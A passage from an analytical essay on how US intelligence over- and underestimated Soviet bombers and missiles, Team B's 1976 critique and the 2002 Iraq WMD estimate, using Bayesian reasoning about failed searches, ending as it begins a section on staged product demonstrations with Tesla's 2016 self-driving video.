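Self-interest can't be the whole explanation. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so scepticism served their interests too. Yet in March 1956 the State Department, the Army and the Navy all concurred in the forecast of 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, although none of them stood to gain any B-52s. Verrier's *Overestimating Soviet Airpower* dates American overestimates of Soviet air strength to the early 1940s, well before either the Bison or an independent US Air Force existed. The Air Force's interest probably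 helped to keep the figure high once doubts appeared, but a shared assumption about Soviet plans better explains why the other agencies accepted it.

### Photographs and factory counts

In the summer of 1956 the United States began flying the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over the Soviet Union. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* reports that the July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and that the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them, although the Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100. Based on the photographs, the White House turned down Air Force requests for additional B-52s to catch up.

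Observers had watched 22 Bisons fly in April, so the empty bases did not mean that there were none. The photographs were evidence against a large force already spread across the Soviet bomber bases. According to the CIA account, they wrote "finis" to the controversy. That is fair for the number of bombers in service in 1956, but the photographs could not show what Soviet factories would build over the next three years, and six months after the flights the agencies still forecast 500 Bisons for mid-1960.

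Secrecy also slowed the correction. Only people in certain posts could see U-2 photographs, and the CIA's security office kept the information out of the agency's publications, so many analysts worked without it. When the CIA began issuing lower production figures in November 1956, it could not reveal why. Some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the lower estimates to hold down military spending, or that the earlier figures had been inflated to win money for the Air Force.

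Counting deliveries from the factories eventually gave a more accurate picture of Soviet bomber strength than the photographs had. In May 1957 the CIA's Board of National Estimates compared the forecasts with the latest evidence in *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*. The previous year's estimate had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in units by mid-1957, but the board now believed there were 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. It noted that the Soviet programme had "again lagged behind our estimates" and agreed that this put the forecast of 800 bombers in doubt.

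Even so, the board advised against publishing an interim correction. It had inconclusive evidence that Bison output was rising at last, and it did not want to revise the bomber figures separately from the other military forecasts. It proposed instead to start work early on that year's main estimate. That estimate still allowed for 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960. The agencies did not conclude until 1958 that the Soviets had probably decided against a rapid build-up with their existing heavy bombers, and they lowered the forecast for 1960 to between 100 and 200.

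## The missile gap: a real test and a false inventory, 1957 to 1961

By the time the agencies stopped forecasting a large Soviet bomber force, they were forecasting a large missile force. The missile gap was the belief, widespread in the United States from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States was. Neither country could stop the other's ICBMs after launch.

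The belief in a missile gap began with a real achievement. On 26 August 1957 the Soviets announced that they had successfully tested an ICBM, and on 4 October they launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence had its own evidence about the missile. Bird and Bird recount in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of studies and documents, that a U-2 had photographed the launch site in Kazakhstan from a distance three weeks before the announcement, and that another flew directly over it two days afterwards. Radar and intercepted flight signals let the Americans follow later tests.

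The agencies could not see how many missiles the Soviets were building. In December 1957 they wrote that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, says there was no solid evidence for that figure. In his account, Air Force intelligence had earlier forecast 500 bombers and kept the number when it switched to forecasting missiles. At the time, the United States planned to have 24 Atlas ICBMs by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

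### How the test made the claim believable

On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", much as he had in January. The Soviets were not mass-producing missiles that could threaten the United States. Their intercontinental missile, which Western analysts called the SS-6, was powerful and reliable, but it weighed about 500,000 pounds, depended on railways and used fuel that crews could not leave in the tanks for long. These drawbacks mattered far more for a weapon than for launching satellites. The Soviets eventually deployed the SS-6 on only four launchers at one complex, according to the agencies' later estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

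The CIA believed him. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts whose history of the episode also appears in Bird and Bird, report that the agency's missile branch had found only limited new evidence that winter. The branch's chief, Roland Inlow, still accepted the claim of mass production as fact in a January memorandum for the White House. He accepted it again in June 1959, in a paper with his colleague Edward Proctor that reviewed how far to trust Soviet statements about missiles.

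The agencies explained their reasoning the following year in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. They had searched exhaustively but had not determined a production rate or found an operational launch site beyond the test range. They still believed production was under way, because more than two years had passed since the first test, most tests had gone well, and the Soviets had been testing more often since early 1959. They wrote that all this lent "credibility to Khrushchev's claim".

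The successful tests lent some support to the claim of mass production, since a country whose missiles kept exploding would be unlikely to mass-produce them. But a country that wanted a satellite launcher, or was working towards a better missile, would also have had a run of successful tests, and the Soviet Union was doing both. The tests were therefore not much more likely under mass production than under either alternative. Americans could confirm that the ICBM had flown and that Sputnik was in orbit, which made Khrushchev's statement about the factories more believable, although nobody in the West could check it. Soviet industry was producing shorter-range missiles in large numbers, and by 1961 US intelligence agencies estimated that this force had 250 to 300 launchers, aimed mostly at Europe.

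Khrushchev had reasons to exaggerate. At the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a panel of historians, Timothy Naftali used Soviet records to argue that the leadership knew it was behind and feared the Americans would take advantage. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces and invest in missiles that would take years to arrive, so he needed a bluff in the meantime. John Prados added that William Whalen, a Soviet spy on the staff of the US Joint Chiefs, had access to the National Intelligence Estimates. If Whalen's reports reached Khrushchev, he could see how well the bluff was working.

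The number of Soviet tests was a better guide than their success. By August 1958 the CIA had counted six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told CIA director Allen Dulles that the true number must be much higher, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for service. Lanphier was right that six tests were too few to support the forecast, but he concluded that the CIA had missed some, when the forecast was wrong. An interagency committee looked for the missing tests and found none. A year later a panel of outside experts, chaired by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, noted that the Soviets had carried out only 15 tests since its last meeting, not the 20 to 30 it had expected. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, though it still thought 400 to 500 missiles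 possible by late 1962.

### The estimates against the outcome

In February 1960 the agencies approved NIE 11-8-59 (the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*), which for the first time made missiles on launchers the main measure of strength. That August they issued NIE 11-8-60, which survives as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. They issued NIE 11-8-61 (the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, 1961) in June 1961 and corrected it that September in NIE 11-8/1-61 (the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*). The table gives the number of ICBMs on launchers. The August 1960 estimate's figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

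| Estimate | Whose figure | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-59 (February 1960) | Joint range | 35 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| | Air Force | 35 | 185 | 640 |
| NIE 11-8-60 (August 1960) | CIA, programme A | – | 150 | 400 |
| | Air Force, programme B | – | 200 | 700 |
| | Army and Navy, programme C | – | 50 | 200 |
| NIE 11-8-61 (June 1961) | Main text | – | 50–100 | 150–300 |
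| | State Department | – | 75–125 | 200–450 |
| | Air Force | – | at least 120 | 550 |
| | Army and Navy | – | "a few" | 100–200 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61 (September 1961) | Main text | – | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| | Air Force | – | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later count | | 4 | 4 | 91 |

In February 1960 no US intelligence agency expected the Soviet Union to have fewer than about 140 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, but it had only four. The agencies explained in the foreword to NIE 11-8-59 that the critical judgment was about Soviet goals, which they had inferred partly from the number of missiles the Soviets would need to attack American bomber bases and missile sites. They calculated that 400 to 500 launchers in mid-1961 would be enough to severely damage the bases and unprotected missile sites. They saw no sign of the crash programme this would require, so they settled on a smaller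 force that seemed adequate for deterrence and pre-emptive attack. They had observed missiles only at the test range, and could not tell from those whether there would be 140 on launchers or four.

### What each service stood to gain

In 1960 the armed services' estimates of Soviet ICBMs matched their budget interests, as their bomber estimates had. The Air Force, which also ran the American ICBMs, gave the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. In February the Army and Navy projected about 140 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961, and the Air Force projected 185. Over the next six months, all three services took part in a search that found no operational launch site outside the test range. The Army and Navy then cut their estimate to 50, while the Air Force raised its own to 200.

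Budget interests cannot explain all the estimates. The State Department did not buy missiles, yet it favoured the high end of the range in February 1960 and gave a higher range than the main text in June 1961. Even the Army and Navy's estimate of 50 was about twelve times too high, and they did not give the correct estimate, "a few", until June 1961.

Allowing for bias also misled people. Kaplan reports that few officials at the CIA or in the Air Force took the Army and Navy's low numbers seriously, partly because the budget motive was so obvious. The Navy's intelligence office also had a poor record, since its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. Above all, Kaplan argues, the low numbers implied that the Soviets posed no great threat to American bombers, which contradicted what nearly everyone assumed about Soviet aims. The officials were right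 to notice the motive, but they should have examined the argument, because its soundness didn't depend on who stood to gain from it. The Army and Navy reasoned that launchers for such a huge, rail-dependent missile would be major construction projects, and that American intelligence would have detected any substantial number of them.

### Why an empty site settled so little

The Americans needed to find only one site to prove that the Soviets had deployed ICBMs. Proving that the Soviets had deployed none was much harder, because a photograph of an empty site rules out that site alone. Bird and Bird write that only full coverage of every potential launch site would have been proof.

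The agencies began by checking suspected sites one at a time. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by a National Security Agency analyst, describes a group that met almost daily and reviewed an average of about six locations a day. The group's predecessor had reported in April 1960 that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site, contradicting the forecast made two months earlier that 35 missiles would be on launchers by the middle of the year. According to Parkinson and Potter, the group reviewed about 95 locations and classed one as confirmed (Tyuratam), none as probable, four as possible, twelve as undetermined and the rest as doubtful or negative.

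The Air Force replied that the collectors were missing the evidence, and there were large areas that no U-2 had crossed. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 on its way to photograph suspected sites, including Plesetsk in the north, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. According to Kaplan, intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's bomber and missile command, gave briefings to show that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. In June 1961 the Air Force allowed that some of its suspected areas might prove to be mistakes, but wrote that "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them", reasoning by which no number of empty sites could have lowered its estimate.

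A large programme is easier to rule out than a small one. Suppose the Soviets had scattered ten launch complexes at random over the likely regions, and good photographs covered half of that area. The chance of missing all ten would be about one in a thousand, while the chance of missing a single complex would be one in two. Partial coverage could therefore refute a forecast of hundreds of launchers long before it could show that there were none, provided that interpreters knew what a complex looked like and the Soviets had not managed to place them all outside the photographed area.

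The scarcity of signs of large-scale construction was also negative evidence. Inlow used American experience to estimate that a force of 500 missiles would require as many as 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. Gaps in U-2 coverage could explain why nobody had photographed a site, but not why there were so few signs of all that activity. In a footnote to NIE 11-8-60, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

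### Corona, Penkovsky and the June estimate

Corona, a secret American photographic satellite, first returned usable film in August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt. That mission produced more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. It gave no direct evidence about ICBMs, but a second successful mission in December photographed the site at Plesetsk. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, offered his services to the CIA and the British, and first met their officers in April 1961. According to a CIA report of 16 May, he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a tremendous ICBM programme that hardly existed, but warned that the Soviets would have many missiles eventually.

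Three weeks later the agencies still estimated 50 to 100 launchers. A footnote to their estimate, NIE 11-8-61, included a clandestine report that closely matches Penkovsky's. In that report, senior Soviet officers said that any success "is magnified to support a pretense" that the country had hundreds of ICBMs, and that talk of hundreds was idle for the present. The agencies said the channel had supplied reliable military information before, but they did not lower their figures to match the report.

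One reason is that the satellites had not yet covered enough ground. The first photographs to identify ICBM complexes firmly came from missions in June and July, too late for the estimate. The agencies also misread evidence they already had. In October 1960 a missile had exploded at Tyuratam, killing the commander of the Soviet rocket forces. Four of the ten ICBMs launched in the first four months of 1961 failed to reach the target area. These were signs of a new, more practical missile, later called the SS-7, and suggested that the Soviets were not relying on the SS-6. The agencies mentioned a new missile as a possibility, but gave more weight to redesigned parts or inexperienced crews as explanations for the failures.

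The method of estimation made the problem worse. The agencies said their direct evidence supported a minimum of two to four operational complexes. They thought a typical complex had four or six launchers, which gives a total of 8 to 24. They reached the June figure of 50 to 100 launchers by assuming 10 to 15 complexes, so most of that figure was an allowance for sites they thought their coverage had probably missed.

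The allowance shrank as coverage grew. In a summer memorandum, which the State Department has published, officials conceded that 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high". By September the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely deployment areas, and many suspected sites had turned out to be empty. The agencies listed five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them previously unsuspected, and had learned that deployed complexes closely resembled the installations at the test range. They now estimated 10 to 25 launchers and concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few SS-6s while developing a better missile. This agreed with Penkovsky's account, which had not been enough on its own. The agencies' new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 proved correct, while the Air Force's forecast of 250 was nearly three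 times the actual number.

### The case for the estimators

The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) includes a draft briefing note from February 1961 in which Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the estimates, defended its work. Kent wrote that the agencies had solid evidence on the missile's range, design and tests, but that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". The agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but they gave them because the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not answer and defence planners could not wait.

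The record supports Kent on candour. In the first paragraph of their conclusions in NIE 11-8-60, the agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of the production rate and could not positively identify any operational site. But their numbers did not reflect this uncertainty. In February 1960 they wrote that the Soviets were unlikely to have more than 200 launchers in mid-1961, but gave no comparable warning that there might be hardly any. In June 1961 they wrote that evidence might be missing because their coverage was too thin or because the Soviets had deployed very little, and that they could not be sure which. A range of 50 to 100 launchers makes sense only if the coverage was too thin. A reader who used only the figures would not have learned that very little deployment was a serious possibility.

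The Soviets could have built a large force. The agencies calculated that one large factory could have produced 200 to 300 missiles by mid-1961, and American analysts tended to underestimate how many ICBMs the Soviets deployed later in the decade, as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges. But the capacity to build missiles was poor evidence that the Soviets were using it. In January 1960, Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, told Congress that the estimates now described what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the basis of the estimates to make the gap disappear. The change was sensible, but it required analysts to estimate Soviet intentions, and they knew even less about those than about Soviet factories.

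The strongest part of the defence is the danger of an underestimate. If the Soviets had had 200 missiles, they might have been able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, and Naftali asks how any president could safely have declared that Khrushchev was bluffing. But overestimates did harm too. Parkinson and Potter say the controversy led directly to the Powers flight, which deprived the United States of its best source of photographs for several months. The danger of being wrong is a reason to prepare for a larger force than the evidence suggests, but planners can do that without anyone raising the estimate of what exists.

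In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, proposed that the agencies publish separate estimates of the largest force the Soviets could possibly have, which he put at 200 launchers, and the force they probably had. He did not ask for the smallest force consistent with the evidence.

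## Correcting too far: Team B in 1976 and Iraq in 2002

By late 1961 photographs from the Corona satellites had shown American analysts that the Soviets had deployed only a handful of ICBMs. Within two years the analysts could count Soviet launchers accurately, but they began to underestimate how many more the Soviets would build.

### The low forecasts of the 1960s

Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the forecasts of those years with the number of ICBM launchers the Soviets eventually had.

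| Estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-63 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| NIE 11-8-64 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| NIE 11-8-65 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| NIE 11-8-66 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The forecasts for the first year or two were generally good. Satellites could photograph silos that the Soviets had started to dig, but analysts had to guess at silos that Soviet leaders had not yet ordered.

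The agencies guessed low because they assumed the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. In 1964 they agreed, without dissent, that Moscow would not try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers. Budget interests do not explain the low forecasts, since even the Air Force forecast only 600 to 900 ICBMs for 1970. The evidence that embarrassment over the missile gap caused them is thin, since the July 1962 estimate still ran somewhat high and the low forecasts that followed had their own rationale.

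That rationale was a form of mirror-imaging, which Richards Heuer treats in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) as a way for analysts to fill gaps in their knowledge. The analysts assumed the Soviets would follow American theory, which held that a few hundred well-protected missiles were enough for deterrence. But the United States, which also wanted mainly to deter, was deploying more than 1,000 ICBMs. If the analysts had assumed the Soviets would follow American practice instead, they would have forecast a thousand or more and come much closer. Critics who can show that an analyst is mirror-imaging therefore still have to work out whether the estimate is too high or too low.

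The same habit had already led the agencies to overestimate some Soviet forces while underestimating others. In February 1960, while still greatly overestimating Soviet ICBMs, they put the Soviet "requirement" for medium- and intermediate-range missiles at 250 launchers. The Soviets eventually deployed 709. American analysts thought of Europe and Asia as peripheral to the US-Soviet contest, and in 1963 they admitted to "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for such a large force there. Garthoff points out that these regions were close to the Soviet Union and held American nuclear forces.

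In "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared official American forecasts from the 1960s with later Soviet deployments and argued that the forecasts had been too low for years. Many critics of defence spending believed instead that Washington habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat and so drove an arms race. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, repeated Wohlstetter's point that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs.

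An essay in The New York Review of Books, written during the debate over the SALT II arms treaty, disputed the conclusion and argued that American experts had usually overestimated the danger. In a later exchange published by the Arms Control Association, one writer accused Wohlstetter of inflating Soviet capabilities and playing down American ones. Garthoff's figures show that a count of Soviet missiles leaves out the American buildup. The Soviets added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972, but the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. It had then turned to fitting several warheads to each missile, and in 1980 it still led by 9,200 warheads to 6,000.

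Both sides in this dispute could cite accurate figures, because American intelligence can look either alarmist or complacent depending on which years and weapons are chosen. Forecasts of Soviet ICBMs made between 1963 and 1968 were too low. Forecasts of bombers in the mid-1950s and of ICBMs from 1957 to 1961 were far too high. Forecasts of how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces were also far too high in every year from 1974 to 1986.

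### Team B's charge against the CIA

By the mid-1970s the Soviets had more ICBMs than the United States, and some of the outsiders on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the government's estimates still understated the Soviet threat. They proposed that a group of sceptics see the same secret data as the government's analysts and write a competing assessment. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Two small panels examined missile accuracy and air defence, and a third, the one usually meant by "Team B", examined Soviet objectives.

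Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led Team B. His associates were William Van Cleave, Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation and two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt. Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz were among the advisers. The group had at most twelve weeks. Its report, published by the CIA as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that the organisers picked analysts already known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. They asked these analysts whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates implied. Nobody set up a team to find out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were less ambitious.

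Team B's central charge was that mirror-imaging was "perhaps the single gravest cause" of American misunderstanding. It argued that satellites and listening posts supplied plenty of facts about Soviet weapons but very few about Soviet purposes. Interpreting a missile count requires some idea of what the missiles are for, and analysts who did not study that question openly assumed, without noticing, that the Soviets had the aims Americans would have had. Since Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, the analysts supposed that Soviet leaders did too and built missiles only to prevent it. Team B held that Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war could be fought and won, and were building the forces to do it.

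The first part of this argument is sound, and the forecasts of the 1960s support it. The second part needed its own evidence, because showing that analysts had assumed one set of Soviet aims without proof did not establish that the Soviets had another. Garthoff concludes that, as far as anyone can now tell, Soviet leaders never believed they could survive and win a nuclear war.

Team B also did some mirror-imaging. The CIA thought the Soviets meant their new Backfire bomber for targets in Europe and Asia. Team B acknowledged the evidence for this view, including the shortage of tanker aircraft, the short training flights and the choice of bases. But it argued that the Backfire could reach the United States if tankers refuelled it on the way, and pointed out that the Americans planned to use their own FB-111 bomber against the Soviet Union the same way. The Soviets eventually used the Backfire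 as the CIA had expected.

### Team B's forecasts and the outcome

| Team B's forecast | Outcome, according to Garthoff |
|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfires built by early 1984 | 235 |
| The SS-16, a mobile ICBM, would "continue apace" | The Soviets deployed none |
| The Soviets would keep the option of turning SS-20 medium-range missiles into ICBMs | They converted none |
| The needs of the civilian economy were unlikely to restrain strategic forces | Military spending grew about 2% a year after 1976, and weapons purchases hardly grew at all |

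Team B also saw no reason to doubt that Soviet civil defence could keep casualties in a nuclear war to a level the leadership would accept, and said the Soviet goal was under 10 million. By 1980, CIA studies had found that an attack would promptly cause about 40 million casualties, including 15 million deaths, even if the Soviets evacuated their cities and filled their shelters.

Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee was less critical. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, it found that outside review was legitimate and that the team had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. It also found that the members represented only one segment of opinion and had spent much of their effort attacking old estimates, though they were supposed to write alternatives to parts of the new one.

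Some of those criticisms of old estimates were sound. Team B noticed that in 1967 the agencies had expected cost to be a major influence on Soviet plans for missile defence, and that by 1971 this argument was gone from the estimates. American policy on missile defence had changed in the meantime, but Team B could find no new evidence about the Soviet economy. Team B also emphasised a source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970, which was twice what the agencies had thought. The agencies had already accepted this correction, which raised the estimated cost of Soviet forces but not the estimated number of missiles.

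Team B's defenders point mainly to its method. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025) credits the exercise with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, by exposing mirror-imaging, political pressure, rivalry between agencies and the habit of judging each weapons programme in isolation. Pipes's own *Team B* (1986) treats the episode as part of the American move away from mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each side is safe because neither could survive a war. Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct effect on the estimates. In his account, it made the CIA's language about Soviet aims more cautious and encouraged like-minded officers in military intelligence, but the later changes in the numbers came from new evidence.

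The official estimates did swing too far the other way. In the early 1970s the agencies underestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. From 1977 to 1980 they overestimated it, which Garthoff attributes to surprisingly good test results and perhaps partly to overcompensation. The new estimates implied that a Soviet first strike could soon destroy most American ICBMs in their silos, a danger that became known as the window of vulnerability. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that some intelligence assessments projected as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Even in 1990 the Soviets had only 10,700 strategic warheads of all kinds. In the mid-1980s the agencies moved the projected date of vulnerability ten years later.

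### The submarine detector that nobody found

Missile submarines were the American nuclear weapons the Soviets had the least hope of destroying, because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. The Americans hunted submarines mostly by sound. The Soviets were also spending heavily on other methods, such as detecting a submarine's magnetic field or the disturbance it leaves in the water. The official estimate in 1975 was that the Soviets had little chance of succeeding within ten years.

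Team B thought this far too confident. It argued that the Soviets had every reason to want such a system and had worked on it for a decade, and that American experts did not fully understand the technologies. Given all that, it wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand." It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems and would deploy more in the next few years.

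Bayesian arithmetic shows the error in this step. Suppose an analyst thinks the Soviets are as likely as not to have deployed a detector, and American intelligence looks for it and finds nothing. If there is no detector, the search is certain to find nothing, ignoring false alarms. If there is one, the chance of finding nothing is one minus the chance that the search would have found it.

| Chance that the search would find a deployed detector | Likelihood ratio, deployed against not deployed | Probability of a deployed detector after the search fails |
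|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 47% |
| 0% | 1 | 50% |

The better the search, the more its failure counts against the detector's existence. A useless search leaves the probability unchanged, and no failed search can raise it. If Team B was right that Americans would not have recognised the new technology, the analyst should stay at 50%, or wherever the evidence about Soviet motives and spending had already put the figure. That supports the cautious conclusion Team B also drew, that the chance of Soviet success was not zero, but not the idea that finding nothing was itself a sign of a hidden system. A simpler explanation for heavy spending with no visible results was that the problem was very hard.

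The mistake is natural because a failed search does change what an analyst should think about concealment. Suppose the 50% chance that the Soviets have a detector is split evenly between one that is perfectly hidden and one that the search would find nine times in ten. After the search fails, the probability of a perfectly hidden detector rises from 25% to 32%, while that of a findable one falls from 25% to 3%. An analyst who is sure that there is a detector will therefore conclude, correctly, that the Soviets must be hiding it well. But the probability that there is no detector also rises, from 50% to 65%, so it remains twice the probability of a perfectly hidden one. A failed search can make perfect concealment more likely relative to imperfect concealment, but never relative to there being no detector.

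The threat did not appear. In a 1981 survey of Soviet military power, the CIA judged that Soviet capabilities against missile submarines would remain poor through the decade.

### What inspectors found in Iraq after 1991

Fifteen years after Team B, American intelligence greatly underestimated Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was bigger and more advanced than American analysts had thought. The Iraqis had been enriching uranium with large electromagnetic separators, a 1940s method that most analysts had dismissed as obsolete. In 1995 Iraq also admitted to a biological weapons programme that it had denied for four years.

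Analysts concluded that Iraq was good at hiding weapons and that they were less likely to find them than they had believed. This reasonable lesson moved them down a row or two in the table above, so a failure to find weapons should have reassured them less than before. Catching Iraqi officials in a lie was also evidence, since governments with something to hide lie more often than those without. But analysts could not learn from this what Iraq still had, and after the inspectors left in December 1998, they had little new information with which to find out.

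### The estimate of October 2002

In October 2002, as Congress debated whether to authorise a war, the agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, whose main findings are in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). The agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They thought it had probably stocked between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year, and that it had mobile factories for making biological agents. Most of them believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon between 2007 and 2009 if it had to make its own fissile material.

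The agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of these programmes. They attributed this to Iraq's "vigorous denial and deception efforts" and cited the discoveries after the Gulf War as proof of how much Iraq could hide. They also declared high confidence that "we are not detecting portions of these weapons programs". No failed search could have reduced that confidence, because the agencies already expected to miss parts of the programmes. They had other grounds for suspicion, including secret reports of purchases and gaps in the accounts that Iraq had given to inspectors. But even here they sometimes treated missing information as evidence of weapons, as when they inferred from the gaps that Saddam Hussein was hiding up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles.

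The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. It thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to keep up its nuclear skills, but it found the evidence of a full programme "inadequate" and declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. Much of the disagreement concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy. Most agencies believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The bureau, relying on experts at the Department of Energy, thought artillery rockets much more likely, partly because Iraq had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret. This reasoning was fair, because if secrecy is evidence of a weapons programme, a lack of secrecy has to count against one. But the bureau did not dissent on chemical and biological weapons, where the estimate was just as wrong.

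The public version of the estimate was worded more confidently than the classified one. In the classified text, the agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile before estimating its size. In the public version, which Kerr reproduces in *Contrasting Views on Iraq's WMD*, they wrote only that Iraq had probably stocked a few hundred metric tons of chemical agents. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the wording that the public version left out.

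### The missing weapons

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, visited several hundred sites in under four months, and found no stockpiles. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American agencies did not revise their estimate, and the invasion began that month.

The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, then searched the country with full access to sites, documents and prisoners. Charles Duelfer, a former weapons inspector, delivered its final report in the autumn of 2004. The report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. Iraq had also ended its nuclear programme that year, and its ability to restart the programme had declined since. The group found some old chemical shells, but no stockpile.

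Duelfer also tried to explain why Saddam had not proved that the weapons were gone. Saddam wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, and hoped to rebuild some of his weapons programmes afterwards. But he also feared Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years in the 1980s, and he wanted the Iranians to think that he might still have chemical weapons. American analysts had reasoned, much as the unravelling argument predicts, that a ruler who could escape sanctions by opening his records but refused must have something to hide, which does not follow if the ruler gains from being suspected.

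In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that US intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Analysts had assumed that Iraq still had weapons and had in effect demanded proof that it did not. They accepted ambiguous evidence that fitted the assumption and explained away evidence that conflicted with it, often as Iraqi deception. The claim about mobile biological factories came largely from one defector, code-named Curveball, whose story was false. The United States had also begun to photograph suspected chemical sites more often, so it saw more trucks there, and analysts mistook this for an increase in Iraqi activity. The commission found no case of political pressure changing a judgement, though it accepted that the expectation of war had not encouraged doubt.

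The political scientist Robert Jervis accepts much of this criticism in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), but he argues that the wrong conclusion was still the most plausible one at the time. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had lied to inspectors for years and was enduring ruinous sanctions that he could apparently have ended. Few people outside the government proposed a better explanation of his behaviour. Jervis thinks more careful analysts would have been much less certain, but would probably not have concluded that Iraq had no weapons.

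A calculation supports his view. Suppose an analyst in October 2002 was 90% sure that Iraq had stockpiles and thought the returning inspectors had a 60% chance of finding any that existed. After the inspectors found nothing, the analyst should still have been 78% sure. That confidence would have fallen below 50% only if the inspectors' chance of success had been above about 89%, and an analyst who remembered 1991 had good reason to think it was lower.

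## Product demonstrations that were edited, staged or selected

Investigators learned what Iraq had only after they could search the country. Outsiders likewise learned the truth about several well-known AI demonstrations later, after an engineer testified, the company published its prompts, or customers began using the product. Most of these demonstrations are old enough to be compared with what the public could eventually buy.

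### Tesla's drive to Palo Alto, 2016

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of one of its cars driving on side streets and a highway and then parking, while the man in the driver's seat kept his hands off the wheel. According to a caption, he was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, the chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the car had driven with "no human input at all".

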